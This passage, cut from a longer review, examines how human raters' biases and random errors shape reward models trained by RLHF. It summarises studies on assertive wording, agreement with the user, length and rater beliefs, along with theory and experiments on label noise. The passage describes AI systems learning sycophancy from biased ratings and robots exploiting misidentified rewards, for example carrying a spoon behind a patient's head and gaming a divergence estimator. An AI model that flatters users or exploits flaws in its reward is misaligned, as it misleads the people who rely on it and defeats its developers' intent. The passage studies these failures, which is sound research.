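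| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers were the least accurate by the researchers' count, but the crowdworkers found the fewest errors in them. The crowdworkers reported factual errors at 57% of the researchers' rate for cautious answers, 21% for answers with no instruction on tone and 9% for assertive ones. If the target preference is for accuracy, this is a large systematic error. Complex language had no comparable effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

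Besides changing tone, the instructions tended to make cautious answers shorter, so these contained fewer claims that could be wrong, and refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased, and they knew the purpose of the experiment. These weaknesses seem unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though, because the crowdworkers ranked the three kinds of answer in exactly the opposite order.

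The table records errors spotted, but a reward model learns from preferences. A separate group of crowdworkers scored the answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought important. They gave slightly higher scores to assertive answers and the lowest scores to cautious ones. Across all answers, assertiveness and quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that this correlation alone does not establish whether assertiveness makes answers seem better or the reverse.

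In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error reduced the overall score. Refusals reduced it the most, while factual errors and misreadings of the request reduced it much less. So an assertive answer may benefit in two ways, because raters miss more of its mistakes and don't heavily penalize the ones they catch.

The same experiment showed that one flaw can affect how people judge another. As an attention check, crowdworkers sometimes saw an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. They correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though being off topic did not make its facts less accurate. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick overall impression and then judge the details to fit it. If so, even separate scores for accuracy, relevance and style will partly reflect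 that overall impression.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma and colleagues tested whether raters prefer sycophantic answers. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite, more concise or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature changes the odds that raters prefer an answer when the other features are equal. The regression correctly predicted the raters' choice in 71.3% of held-out comparisons, close to the 72% achieved by a much larger reward model.

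Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer people preferred, though sounding authoritative was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped an answer to win. The effects were small, with any single feature changing an answer's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that is a bonus of about 0.24 points, much less than the 1.5 points in the earlier illustration of raters who reward agreement. The method pulls all its estimates towards zero, so the true effects may be somewhat larger. A feature missing from the list could also explain part of the result, and the method relies on GPT-4 to recognise truth and agreement.

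Sharma and colleagues then ran an experiment on 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, five crowdworkers without internet access chose between an answer that corrected the user and explained why, and an answer that argued persuasively for the mistake. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

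The false answers in this experiment were unusually persuasive because the researchers generated 4,096 candidates for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The crowdworkers were also judging answers about someone else's misconception, so the answers did not flatter them. Their mistakes show how persuasive a false argument can be to people who cannot check it, which may differ from how much people like to hear that they are right.

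In a much larger analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) point out that agreement is often the correct response. If a user says that Paris is the capital of France, a rater who prefers the answer that agrees has made no error. The researchers therefore had a language model judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer supported it. The model matched the labels of human experts about 92% of the time on one set of test items and about 93% on another.

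The researchers graded 41,783 examples from three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers act as the user. In Chatbot Arena, real users vote on answers to their own prompts. In Community Alignment, which was designed to study differences in values, people from five countries choose among four answers. For each dataset, the researchers took the share of comparisons in which the winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. The table gives the results in percentage points.

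| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties are common, which makes the overall gaps look smaller. Without ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Using two other language models as graders gave gaps in the same direction.

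The gaps for valid factual claims are not evidence of bias if the target preference is for accuracy. The bottom row, which covers invalid moral or interpersonal claims, is more informative. Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured agreement with these claims, HH-RLHF crowdworkers favoured it slightly, and Community Alignment raters leaned against it. One plausible reason is that Chatbot Arena voters are often judging answers to their own claims, whereas HH-RLHF crowdworkers are role-playing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest that each project's instructions and purpose affect how people judge. The datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the raters.

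The two analyses of existing data have complementary weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues controlled for truthfulness, as judged by GPT-4, but did not separate users who were right from users who were wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did separate them, but because they did not control for the answers' other qualities, an agreeable answer may have won because it was also clearer or more detailed. Both found that raters modestly favour agreement with the user on average. The later study also found that this preference can vanish or reverse with different raters, prompts and instructions, so it is not a constant of human judgement. How much the preference explains sycophancy in trained models depends on how optimisation affects it.

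### Length and formatting

Practitioners often worry that raters reward length for its own sake. An appendix to *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* plots quality scores against word count and shows that people preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive. But the researchers did not vary length separately from content. Longer answers often contain more useful information, and preferring them for that reason is not a bias if the target preference is for helpfulness. To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter would have to pad an answer without adding information, then see whether it won more comparisons.

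Hosking and colleagues also mention an earlier study of programming questions in which people preferred human answers more often, but still preferred ChatGPT's 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The study's researchers attributed the preference for ChatGPT's answers to their wordy, chatty style, which doesn't separate the effect of length from that of tone.

There is even less evidence on formatting. The closest of Sharma and colleagues' 23 features was whether an answer was "structured", which they defined as organised in a clear and logical way. Bullet points are neither necessary nor sufficient to meet that definition. A preference for clear organisation would also be reasonable. A test of formatting would present the same sentences once as plain paragraphs and once with headings, bold type and lists.

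### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Raters' beliefs about the model in training may also bias their comparisons. For example, a self-driving car might have a choice between a fast route close to a cliff and a slow, safe one. A rater who trusts the car may prefer the fast route, while a rater who expects it to swerve may prefer the slow one, even if both want the same thing from a car.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, ran an experiment with simulated driving videos. They randomly assigned participants to watch a clip of a car driving well, a clip of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no clip. All participants then compared 15 pairs of new videos. Both videos in a pair showed legal driving on the same path for the same length of time, but one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Of the 259 participants,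 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers randomly dropped eight of those to leave 46 in each group.

People who had watched the crash chose caution more often than people who had watched good driving. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015) but small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that in random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had watched the crash would be the more cautious 31 percentage points more often than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched no clip. To remove careless answers, the researchers analyzed only those in which participants said they were extremely confident. But a clip could also affect participants' confidence, in which case the filter may have removed different kinds of answers from each group.

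Whether these beliefs cause errors depends on the target preference. If the rater's job is to say which video shows better driving, an unrelated crash should make no difference. Dandekar and colleagues instead ask which comparisons would produce the best car after training. By that standard, a rater should take the car's abilities into account, and the error lies in misjudging them. They prove a limit on the damage in a simple setting, where the rater makes no random errors and the agent learns separately what to do in each situation. If the rater misjudges the value of an action by δ, the trained agent's expected total reward falls by at most

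δ / (1 − γ)

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on each future step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, misjudging an action by 1 point could cost up to 10 points.

They also simulated raters in a small grid world with a goal and two cliffs. Some agents moved at random part of the time, and the simulated raters held different beliefs about how often. An agent that never moved at random earned an average reward of 7.92 when its raters knew this, but 3.49 when they thought 10% of its moves were random. An agent that moved at random half the time earned −7.36 when its raters knew this and −8.45 when they thought it never did. But accurate beliefs did not always help, as an agent with 10% random moves earned 3.11 when its raters thought it made none and 1.47 when they were right.

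The participants in this study judged driving videos rather than text. A similar effect could easily occur with language models, for instance if raters who think a model is bad at arithmetic mark down an answer because it attempts a calculation. But we can't estimate the size of that effect from the results on driving videos.

### The rater's state of mind

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that stressful work changes what raters reward. They predict that people who spend long periods under stress come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional support and that delay practical advice. They expect this preference to be strongest on prompts about distress or loneliness and nearly absent on neutral questions.

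Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer indirect evidence. Researchers and journalists have documented psychological strain among content moderators and people who label harmful material, who may see violent or abusive content all day with little support. Psychologists have also found that people's feelings influence their judgements. Much less public evidence exists about people who compare AI answers, and the two researchers do not know whether the same workers do both jobs, or whether strain has ever altered a comparison.

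The rest of the argument is a model in which a fraction f of comparisons comes from raters under strain, and strain raises their probability of picking the comforting answer by δ. The overall probability of picking that answer then rises by f · δ. If 20% of comparisons come from strained raters and strain adds 15 percentage points, the overall probability rises by 3 points. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose both inputs for illustration, so the 3 points are not an estimate of a real effect.

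They also give a formula for how far correlation between raters shrinks the effective number of observations. For groups of n raters whose judgements have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by

1 + (n − 1)ρ

If 1,000 raters are split into groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. Statisticians routinely use this calculation for clustered surveys, but nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters. The correlation makes the overall preference less certain and the bias harder to detect, but it does not change the size of the bias.

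A direct test would track whether individual raters' preferences shift as they see more distressing material. Only the companies that hold the raters' records can run it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study that would instead measure the emotional style of three versions of one open model. The pilot could show whether their measures work, but not whether strained raters caused any difference in style.

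### Which biases are best established

The evidence is strongest for assertive wording, because the researchers varied the tone and compared the crowdworkers' judgements with an independent check of the facts. However, they tested whether people notice errors, and the effect of assertive wording on comparisons is less certain. Two datasets collected in quite different ways support the preference for agreement, but it is modest, it nearly disappears in a third dataset, and part of it is a justified preference for correct answers. The evidence for the effect of beliefs about the agent comes from a single small randomised experiment about cars.

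The evidence here for a length bias consists of correlations that could arise because longer answers are more useful, and the evidence for a formatting bias is weaker. The effect of raters' mental state remains a hypothesis. A theorist who wants to assume a systematic error of known form therefore has the best grounds for assuming a bias towards confident answers, but would still have to guess its size in any new set of comparisons.

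## What random error does to reward learning

Theorists can prove that reward learning works if raters have none of these biases and err only at random. If each answer has a true score and raters' picks follow the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted scores approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, except for an additive constant that can't be determined from comparisons. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) lists proofs of this kind going back to 2004. In all of them, the preference to be learned is for the answer with the higher true score.

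### A guarantee for unbiased raters

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out how fast the fitted scores improve. They describe each answer by d numbers, its features, which in a language model would usually come from the network with its last layer removed. The true score is a weighted sum of the features. The developer knows the features and has to learn the weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weights fitted by maximum likelihood satisfy

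error ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) + λB² )

The error on the left is essentially the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the fitted and true score gaps across the pairs that raters compared. The terms on the right are these.

- n is the number of comparisons. With λ at zero, four times as many comparisons halve the bound.
- d is the number of features. More features mean more weights to learn, so the developer needs more comparisons.
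- δ is the chance that the bound fails. It enters through a logarithm, so demanding a much smaller chance of failure costs little.
- γ is the slope of the logistic curve at a score gap of L · B, where L limits the size of the features and B the size of the weights.
- λ is a small number that the theorist chooses to handle combinations of features that no comparison tested. It can be zero if the comparisons cover every combination that matters.
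- C is a fixed constant.

The slope γ falls quickly as L · B grows, from 0.197 when L · B is 1 to 0.045 when it is 3 and 0.007 when it is 5, because the logistic curve is nearly flat at large gaps. Since the bound contains γ², keeping the bound at the same level takes about 19 times as many comparisons when L · B is 3 as when it is 1, and almost 900 times as many when it is 5. Raters pick the better answer 99.3% of the time at a gap of 5 and 99.8% at a gap of 6, so a developer needs a great many comparisons to tell the two gaps apart.

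Zhu and colleagues assume that raters pick according to the Bradley–Terry model, and the standard argument for such a bound uses this assumption twice. Each pick is scored 1 for A and 0 for B, and the probability of A under the true weights is subtracted from the score. If Bradley–Terry holds, these differences average zero, so they mostly cancel and their sum grows only like √n. The logistic curve also ensures that weights far from the true ones fit the data clearly worse, by an amount that grows like n. Together, these make the error shrink like 1/√n. If raters share a leaning towards some feature, the differences no longer average zero. Their sum then grows as fast as n, so extra comparisons do not shrink the resulting error.

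The guarantee applies to pairs like those that raters compared, which may not include the answers a trained policy writes. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers and unbiased raters in which the policy that always picks the highest fitted score falls, on average, at least 0.1 points short of the best policy, for any number of comparisons above one. An answer that raters seldom compared can get a high score by chance, and the policy then picks it. They propose rating each policy by its lowest plausible value given the data, which makes the shortfall shrink like 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. They see the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF as a rough substitute.

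Some theorists drop the features and give every item its own score. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove convergence for this version under very general patterns of comparison. They treat the items as points in a network and the comparisons as links. The error for two items depends partly on how well connected the whole network is and partly on the "effective resistance" between the two, a quantity from electrical circuits that is low when many short chains of comparisons connect them. This approach suits Chatbot Arena but not reward modelling, where most answers appear in a single comparison and the network breaks into isolated pairs. A guarantee for RLHF therefore has to assume that items share features and that the true score depends on those features in the form the reward model uses.

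### Why noise can help

Replacing noisy raters with perfect ones would remove some information. If all raters pick A over B, the developer learns that A is better but not by how much, because any positive gap in reward would produce the same picks. Maximum likelihood then pushes the estimated gap towards infinity. If 73% of noisy raters pick A, the Bradley–Terry model estimates a gap of about 1 point.

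The size of the difference between two rewards matters whenever a policy has to take a risk. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a gamble. An agent can take a safe action worth 0 points or a risky one that wins half the time and loses 10 points otherwise. If a win is worth 11 points, the risky action is worth 0.5 points on average and the agent should take it, but if a win is worth 9, the average is −0.5 and the agent should not. In both cases, raters who compare the outcomes without error prefer the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss. The developer therefore cannot learn which action is better from any number of these comparisons. This proves the paper's Theorem 3.2, that noiseless comparisons of outcomes do not always identify a reward good enough to determine the best policy.

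A chatbot faces the same choice when it can either guess or admit that it does not know. Raters may agree that a correct guess is better than admitting ignorance, which is better than a wrong guess. That ranking does not determine whether the chatbot should guess when it is 50% sure.

Bradley–Terry noise provides the missing information. In the table, the stakes of the gamble are reduced by a factor of ten, so a loss subtracts 1 point and a win adds either 1.1 or 0.9.

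| | Win worth 1.1 | Win worth 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the risk | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Noiseless raters: win over safe | 100% | 100% |
| Noiseless raters: safe over loss | 100% | 100% |
| Bradley–Terry raters: win over safe | 75.0% | 71.1% |
| Bradley–Terry raters: safe over loss | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The risk is worth taking if raters favour the win over the safe outcome by a larger majority than they favour the safe outcome over the loss. About a thousand comparisons of each pair would normally show whether the first majority is nearer 75% or 71%. At the original stakes, the noise would be much less useful. Raters would wrongly pick the safe outcome over the win about 17 times in a million comparisons if the win were worth 11, and 123 times if it were worth 9.

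*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves the general version, in which noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones. If raters make unlimited comparisons between all possible stretches of behaviour, with Bradley–Terry noise of known strength, the comparisons determine the reward for everything that can actually happen. If the same raters make no errors, the developer can always multiply the reward by a positive number without contradicting any comparison. In some environments, the developer can also stretch some gaps between rewards and shrink others, as long as the order stays the same and zero stays at zero.

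Raters could also reveal the relative sizes of rewards without noise, by comparing gambles instead of outcomes. A rater could say without error whether she would take the 50–50 risk, and Skalse and colleagues prove that enough noiseless comparisons of this sort recover the relative sizes of rewards. Economists have relied on the same idea since von Neumann and Morgenstern's work in the 1940s. Knox and colleagues propose that raters judge decisions by "regret", meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available. A rater who judges this way approves of a good risk even when it turns out badly, and noiseless comparisons then do determine the best policy. This requires a more demanding assumption, that the rater knows which decisions were good. In the chatbot example, she would have to judge whether guessing was wise given the information the model had, but she usually sees only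 whether the guess was right.

Even if the noise in human comparisons follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, we cannot determine from the comparisons whether a constant has been added to the reward. The constant is harmless when a policy writes one answer and stops, but it can matter when an agent decides how long to keep going. Knox and colleagues describe a simple maze in which the agent loses 1 point at every step until it reaches the goal. Adding 2 points to every step does not change comparisons between clips of equal length, but the agent now gains 1 point per step, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever.

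### When the assumed noise is wrong

The developer reads the sizes off the logistic curve, so they are only as accurate as that curve. Skalse and colleagues warn that their positive results "rely very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise" and on unlimited data.

Some wrong assumptions about the noise have mild effects. If raters are uniformly less reliable than the model assumes, so that a gap of 2 produces the choices expected from a gap of 1, every fitted gap is half its true size. The gaps keep their proportions, so the fitted reward still evaluates the gamble correctly. But the reward now has half as much weight relative to the KL penalty, so training produces the same policy as the true reward would with β twice as large.

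Carelessness also distorts the proportions. The casual users in *Users as Annotators* sometimes click without reading. Suppose their attention η is 0.5 and the developer, unaware of their carelessness, fits the usual formula.

| True gap | Attentive users' picks | Careless users' picks | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 73% | 62% | 0.47 |
| 3 points | 95% | 73% | 0.98 |

The larger gap is three times the smaller one, but the fitted gaps differ by a factor of about two. Suppose a correct guess is worth 1 point more than admitting ignorance, a wrong guess is worth 3 points less, and users compare each guess only with the admission. The chatbot should then guess only when it is more than 75% sure. Under the fitted scores, guessing looks worthwhile above 67%, so a chatbot that is 70% sure will guess when it should not. This error comes entirely from using the wrong curve for unbiased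 noise. No user in this example leans towards guessing, and the fitted scores rank the three responses in the right order.

A wrong noise model can even produce the wrong ranking. The careless users follow one curve for every pair, but in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* the noise varies from pair to pair because some differences are harder to notice than others. To put numbers on one of its examples, suppose the true order of three answers is A, B, C, and raters pick A over B 52.5% of the time, A over C 52.5% and B over C 62.2%. The better answer wins every comparison. But with equal numbers of comparisons of each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives A about 0.27, B about 0.33 and C zero. It ranks B above A, although most raters prefer A, because B's clear win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

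A developer could try to avoid such mistakes by letting each pair have its own level of reliability, but that again removes the information about sizes. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* proves that any set of distinct scores can then fit the data perfectly, as long as the majority's choice never scores below its rival. To recover sizes from noise, a theorist must assume more about the noise than that the majority is right. Zhao and colleagues instead remove the noise altogether for their impossibility result.

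### Experiments with simulated errors

Experimenters can test what random error does with a simulated rater whose true scores they know. The largest recent test is in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, where Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater and treated its scores as the target preference. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users, had a small language model write 600 answers to each, and paired the answers into 300,000 comparisons. In one version, the higher-scoring answer always won. In the other, they drew each winner at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, which flipped 33.6% of the labels. They trained much smaller reward models on each version, used them for best-of-N selection on 128 new prompts with N up to 8,192, and scored the selected answers with the 70-billion-parameter model.

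Their theory predicts how much selection can gain. Let s be the spread of true scores among answers, M the number of comparisons, p the share of answers relevant to a given prompt and K the KL divergence allowed between the policy and the starting model. Then

gain ≤ s · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

This ceiling is the same with noiseless and noisy comparisons, because its derivation uses only the number of answers that appear in them. Noise can keep a developer further below the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues prove that, under Bradley–Terry noise, a suitable set of comparisons still allows gains that grow at a similar rate. Growth is slow in either case. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the square root of log M only from about 2.5 to 3.6.

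The experiments roughly followed this predicted curve. For the smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain with noiseless labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the figures were 98.9% and 96.3%. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest model's noisy results about equally well.

Having a third of the labels wrong was less serious than it sounds because, under the Bradley–Terry model, mistakes are concentrated among pairs of nearly equal answers. The fits measure the shape of the curve, not its height, so they do not show that noise was harmless. Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy labels need more data before the predicted pattern emerges clearly. Most importantly, they generated the noise with the same formula that the reward models assume. The study is good evidence that reward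 learning tolerates a lot of random error of this form, but it did not test human raters, which Aouad and colleagues leave for future work.

An older experiment gave a less reassuring result. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots from comparisons by a simulated rater. They began with 52,326 error-free labels for each task and tested whether the reward model could predict comparisons it had not seen. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

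| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In most recorded attempts at the feeding task, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. Judging the recorded attempts by either criterion gave almost the same results, but the trained robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

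Tien and colleagues then added four kinds of rater error separately. One rater followed the Bradley–Terry model, one had 10% of its labels flipped, one gave less weight to the early part of each attempt, and one skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor. Only the first two errors are purely random, since the third is systematic and the fourth changes which comparisons the developer receives. The reward models' test accuracy stayed high, but the policies became much worse. This happened even with the Bradley–Terry rater, which mislabelled less than 3% of the comparisons and led to accuracy at least as high as with the error-free rater. Training the reward model on more of that rater's comparisons seemed to worsen the problem.

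This is consistent with the convergence guarantee, which applies only to pairs like those in the data. In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, on a scale where zero means equivalent. The reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from error-free labels on the behaviour that the rater had compared (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the behaviour that the policies produced in training (0.164 against 0.130). A developer who checked only held-out comparisons would therefore have preferred the worse reward model. The robots often failed with error-free labels too, so noise worsened an existing weakness.

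The two experiments differ in how far the policy could move from its starting behaviour. Aouad and colleagues only chose among answers that the starting model had written, or gave more weight to the better ones, whereas Tien and colleagues' robots had a million training steps to find behaviour unlike anything the rater had seen. That probably explains much of the difference in results, though the tasks and models differed too. Tien and colleagues tried to keep a robot near familiar behaviour by penalising divergence from the training data, but it did even worse. They had to estimate the divergence with another trained model, and the robot learned to exploit that model's mistakes. Developers of language models avoid this weakness because they can compute the KL penalty directly from the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give each answer.

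## What a reward model learns from biased comparisons

In the earlier example, the restaurant owner's sales forecast contains an arithmetic mistake. One answer corrects it and the other agrees with her. Suppose the target preference favors the more accurate answer, so that the correct answer beats the agreeable one by 0.5 in log-odds. Raters who err only at random, with Bradley–Terry noise, would pick the correct answer 62% of the time.

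Suppose the raters also have a bias of 1.0 towards the agreeable answer. Their log-odds of picking the correct answer fall to 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, so they pick the agreeable answer 62% of the time. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood reproduces that percentage and gives the agreeable answer a reward lead of 0.5. The fitting has worked as intended, because no other lead would predict the raters' picks as well.

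A reward model learns any bias that attaches to individual answers as part of their score. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows that if raters add a bonus b to an answer whose true score is u, the Bradley–Terry model fits their choices perfectly with a score of u + b. If the bonus is for agreement and the reward model can recognise agreement, it will also give the bonus to agreeable answers that no rater has compared.

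### Leaning raters and flipped labels

If there is no lean but 20% of the labels flip at random, the correct answer wins 0.8 × 62.2% + 0.2 × 37.8%, or about 57%, of comparisons, and its reward lead shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3. The correct answer stays ahead as long as fewer than half of the labels flip. The table shows how often it wins when its true lead is larger.

| True lead of the correct answer | Random error only | Plus 20% random flips | Plus a lean of 1.0 |
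|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 88% |

The number of wrong labels is a poor predictor of whether the learned ranking is wrong. Random flips produce almost twice as many wrong labels as the lean at a true lead of 3, and equally many at a true lead of 2, but neither kind of error changes the ranking in these cases. Only the lean can put the wrong answer ahead, and it does so whenever the true lead is below 1.

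When the original pair is compared 101 times instead of once, the correct answer's chance of winning the majority rises from 57% to about 93% under random flips. Under the lean, it falls from 38% to less than 1%.

Even if only 23% of raters lean towards agreement by 3.0 and the rest do not lean at all, the agreeable answer gets slightly more than half of the picks. Smaller shifts have smaller effects, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if the raters' state of mind moves an even split to 53%, the favoured answer gains a reward lead of about 0.12.

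A lean of 1.0 is larger than the measured average. Sharma and colleagues' regression implied that agreement was worth at most about 0.24. With that lean, the correct answer would keep a lead of 0.26 and win 56% of comparisons, and only pairs with a true gap below 0.24 would end up in the wrong order. But the lean could be much larger than average on some kinds of prompt.

### The label-noise objection

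Neural networks can learn from very bad labels, so one might expect a modest bias in human ratings to do little harm. In the best-known study, *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, adding up to 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. At that extreme, only about 11 of every 101 labels were right, compared with 10 by chance. The best network still classified more than 90% of the test images correctly. On harder images, accuracy reached 85% on one dataset with ten random labels per clean label, and 70% on another with five.

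The networks succeeded because the random labels were spread evenly over the ten digits and roughly cancelled out, which left a small surplus of correct labels for each digit. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove a general version of this result for noise that is equally likely to produce each wrong label. With K possible labels, suitable networks approach the best achievable accuracy as data accumulate, provided the chance of a wrong label is below (K − 1)/K. That limit is 90% for ten digits and 50% for a comparison, which has only two possible labels.

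When there are ten digits to choose from, errors can be spread over nine wrong labels, so the right label can be the most common with little more than a tenth of the total. A comparison has only one wrong answer, so the right answer leads only if raters choose it more than half the time. The biased raters choose it 38% of the time.

Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors that favoured particular digits. With 20 noisy labels for each clean one, they made one wrong digit increasingly common until it appeared as often as the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under evenly spread noise until the two were almost equally common. They conclude that networks tolerate structured noise "as long as the correct label remains the most likely". They did not test the situation in the restaurant example, where the wrong label is more common than the right one.

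*Label Noise* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of noise. Symmetric noise is equally likely for every item and correct label, label-dependent noise varies with the correct label, and instance-dependent noise can also vary with the item. Under symmetric noise, a learner can ignore the noise and still find the right classifier, a property called immunity. A bias towards agreement is instance-dependent, because errors occur mostly in pairs where the worse answer is the agreeable one. Some theorists have proved guarantees for instance-dependent noise by assuming that the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the clean ones, but that assumption is false in the restaurant example.

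A low error rate across a whole dataset does not guarantee that a reward model will learn the right preferences. Suppose 10% of comparisons pair a correct answer with an agreeable but incorrect one, and raters choose the agreeable answer in 62% of these comparisons and make mistakes in 10% of the rest. Only about 15% of all labels are wrong, but a reward model that can distinguish these pairs from the others will still learn to score the agreeable answer higher.

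*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue, starts from Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that because raters make regular, predictable errors, a model that accurately captures their feedback will misrepresent what they want. One participant asks why a reward model that is "a little off" would be catastrophic. The other replies that small errors everywhere would be fine, but that ratings are "predictably spectacularly far off" in many situations. The reply draws its examples, partly from memory, from research on happiness, such as people's failure to anticipate how much a long commute will affect them.

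Those examples do not show how often people badly misjudge AI answers. Hosking and colleagues' experiment gives more direct evidence: crowdworkers reported factual errors in assertive answers only 9% as often as the researchers did. Whether such mistakes would be catastrophic depends on what the AI system can do and how hard developers optimise it.

The kind of mistake also matters, because a network may be able to imitate some kinds. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studies strong models that learn from weaker models' labels. In a synthetic experiment, some weak labellers used a subset of the strong model's features, so the strong model could imitate their mistakes perfectly. Other labels had random errors, which no model could predict. Besides the share of correct labels, the structure of the mistakes had a major effect on the results. A bias towards answers that agree with the user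 is probably easy to imitate, because language models can recognise such agreement fairly reliably.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested how two kinds of label noise affect reward models. Its models scored 0.804 on RewardBench when a quarter of their training labels were random, 0.757 when half were, and 0.532 when all were, with 0.5 being chance. Under what the paper calls systematic shift noise, performance hardly changed. The paper describes these shifts as calibration errors, which concern how raters use a grading scale. A rater can use the scale too generously without favouring any particular kind of answer, so this result does not show that reward models tolerate a bias towards agreement.

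### The cost of tolerated noise

Even noise that leaves the ranking intact increases the amount of data needed. In Rolnick and colleagues' digit experiments, a network needed 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy when each came with ten noisy ones, and 10,000 when each came with fifty. Including the noisy labels, the total rose from 22,000 to 510,000.

Accuracy also fails to reflect some of the damage to a reward model. *Aligning to Illusions* describes an experiment that swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of HH-RLHF comparisons, then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The smaller model's accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% swapped and fell to chance only at 50%. But the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers halved sooner, with about 16% of labels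 swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The flipping formula predicts that a small gap halves at 25%.

Purely random label errors can give a reward model a systematic preference. When half the labels were swapped, which made them useless, the correlation between reward and answer length rose to 0.39, from 0.16 with the original labels. Perhaps the network then relies on features that are easy to measure.

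In the experiment, swapping labels also did more harm on pairs with small reward gaps. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps left almost no signal, and the smaller model then ranked 40% of pairs differently, compared with 23% after swaps on the pairs with the largest gaps. The paper suggests that close pairs contribute disproportionately to what a reward model learns.

Bradley–Terry noise also mostly affects close pairs, and Aouad and colleagues found that reward models still performed well when it flipped a third of the labels. The crucial difference is probably that Bradley–Terry noise never makes the worse answer more likely to win than the better one, whereas this experiment artificially introduced systematic errors by reversing every pair it selected.

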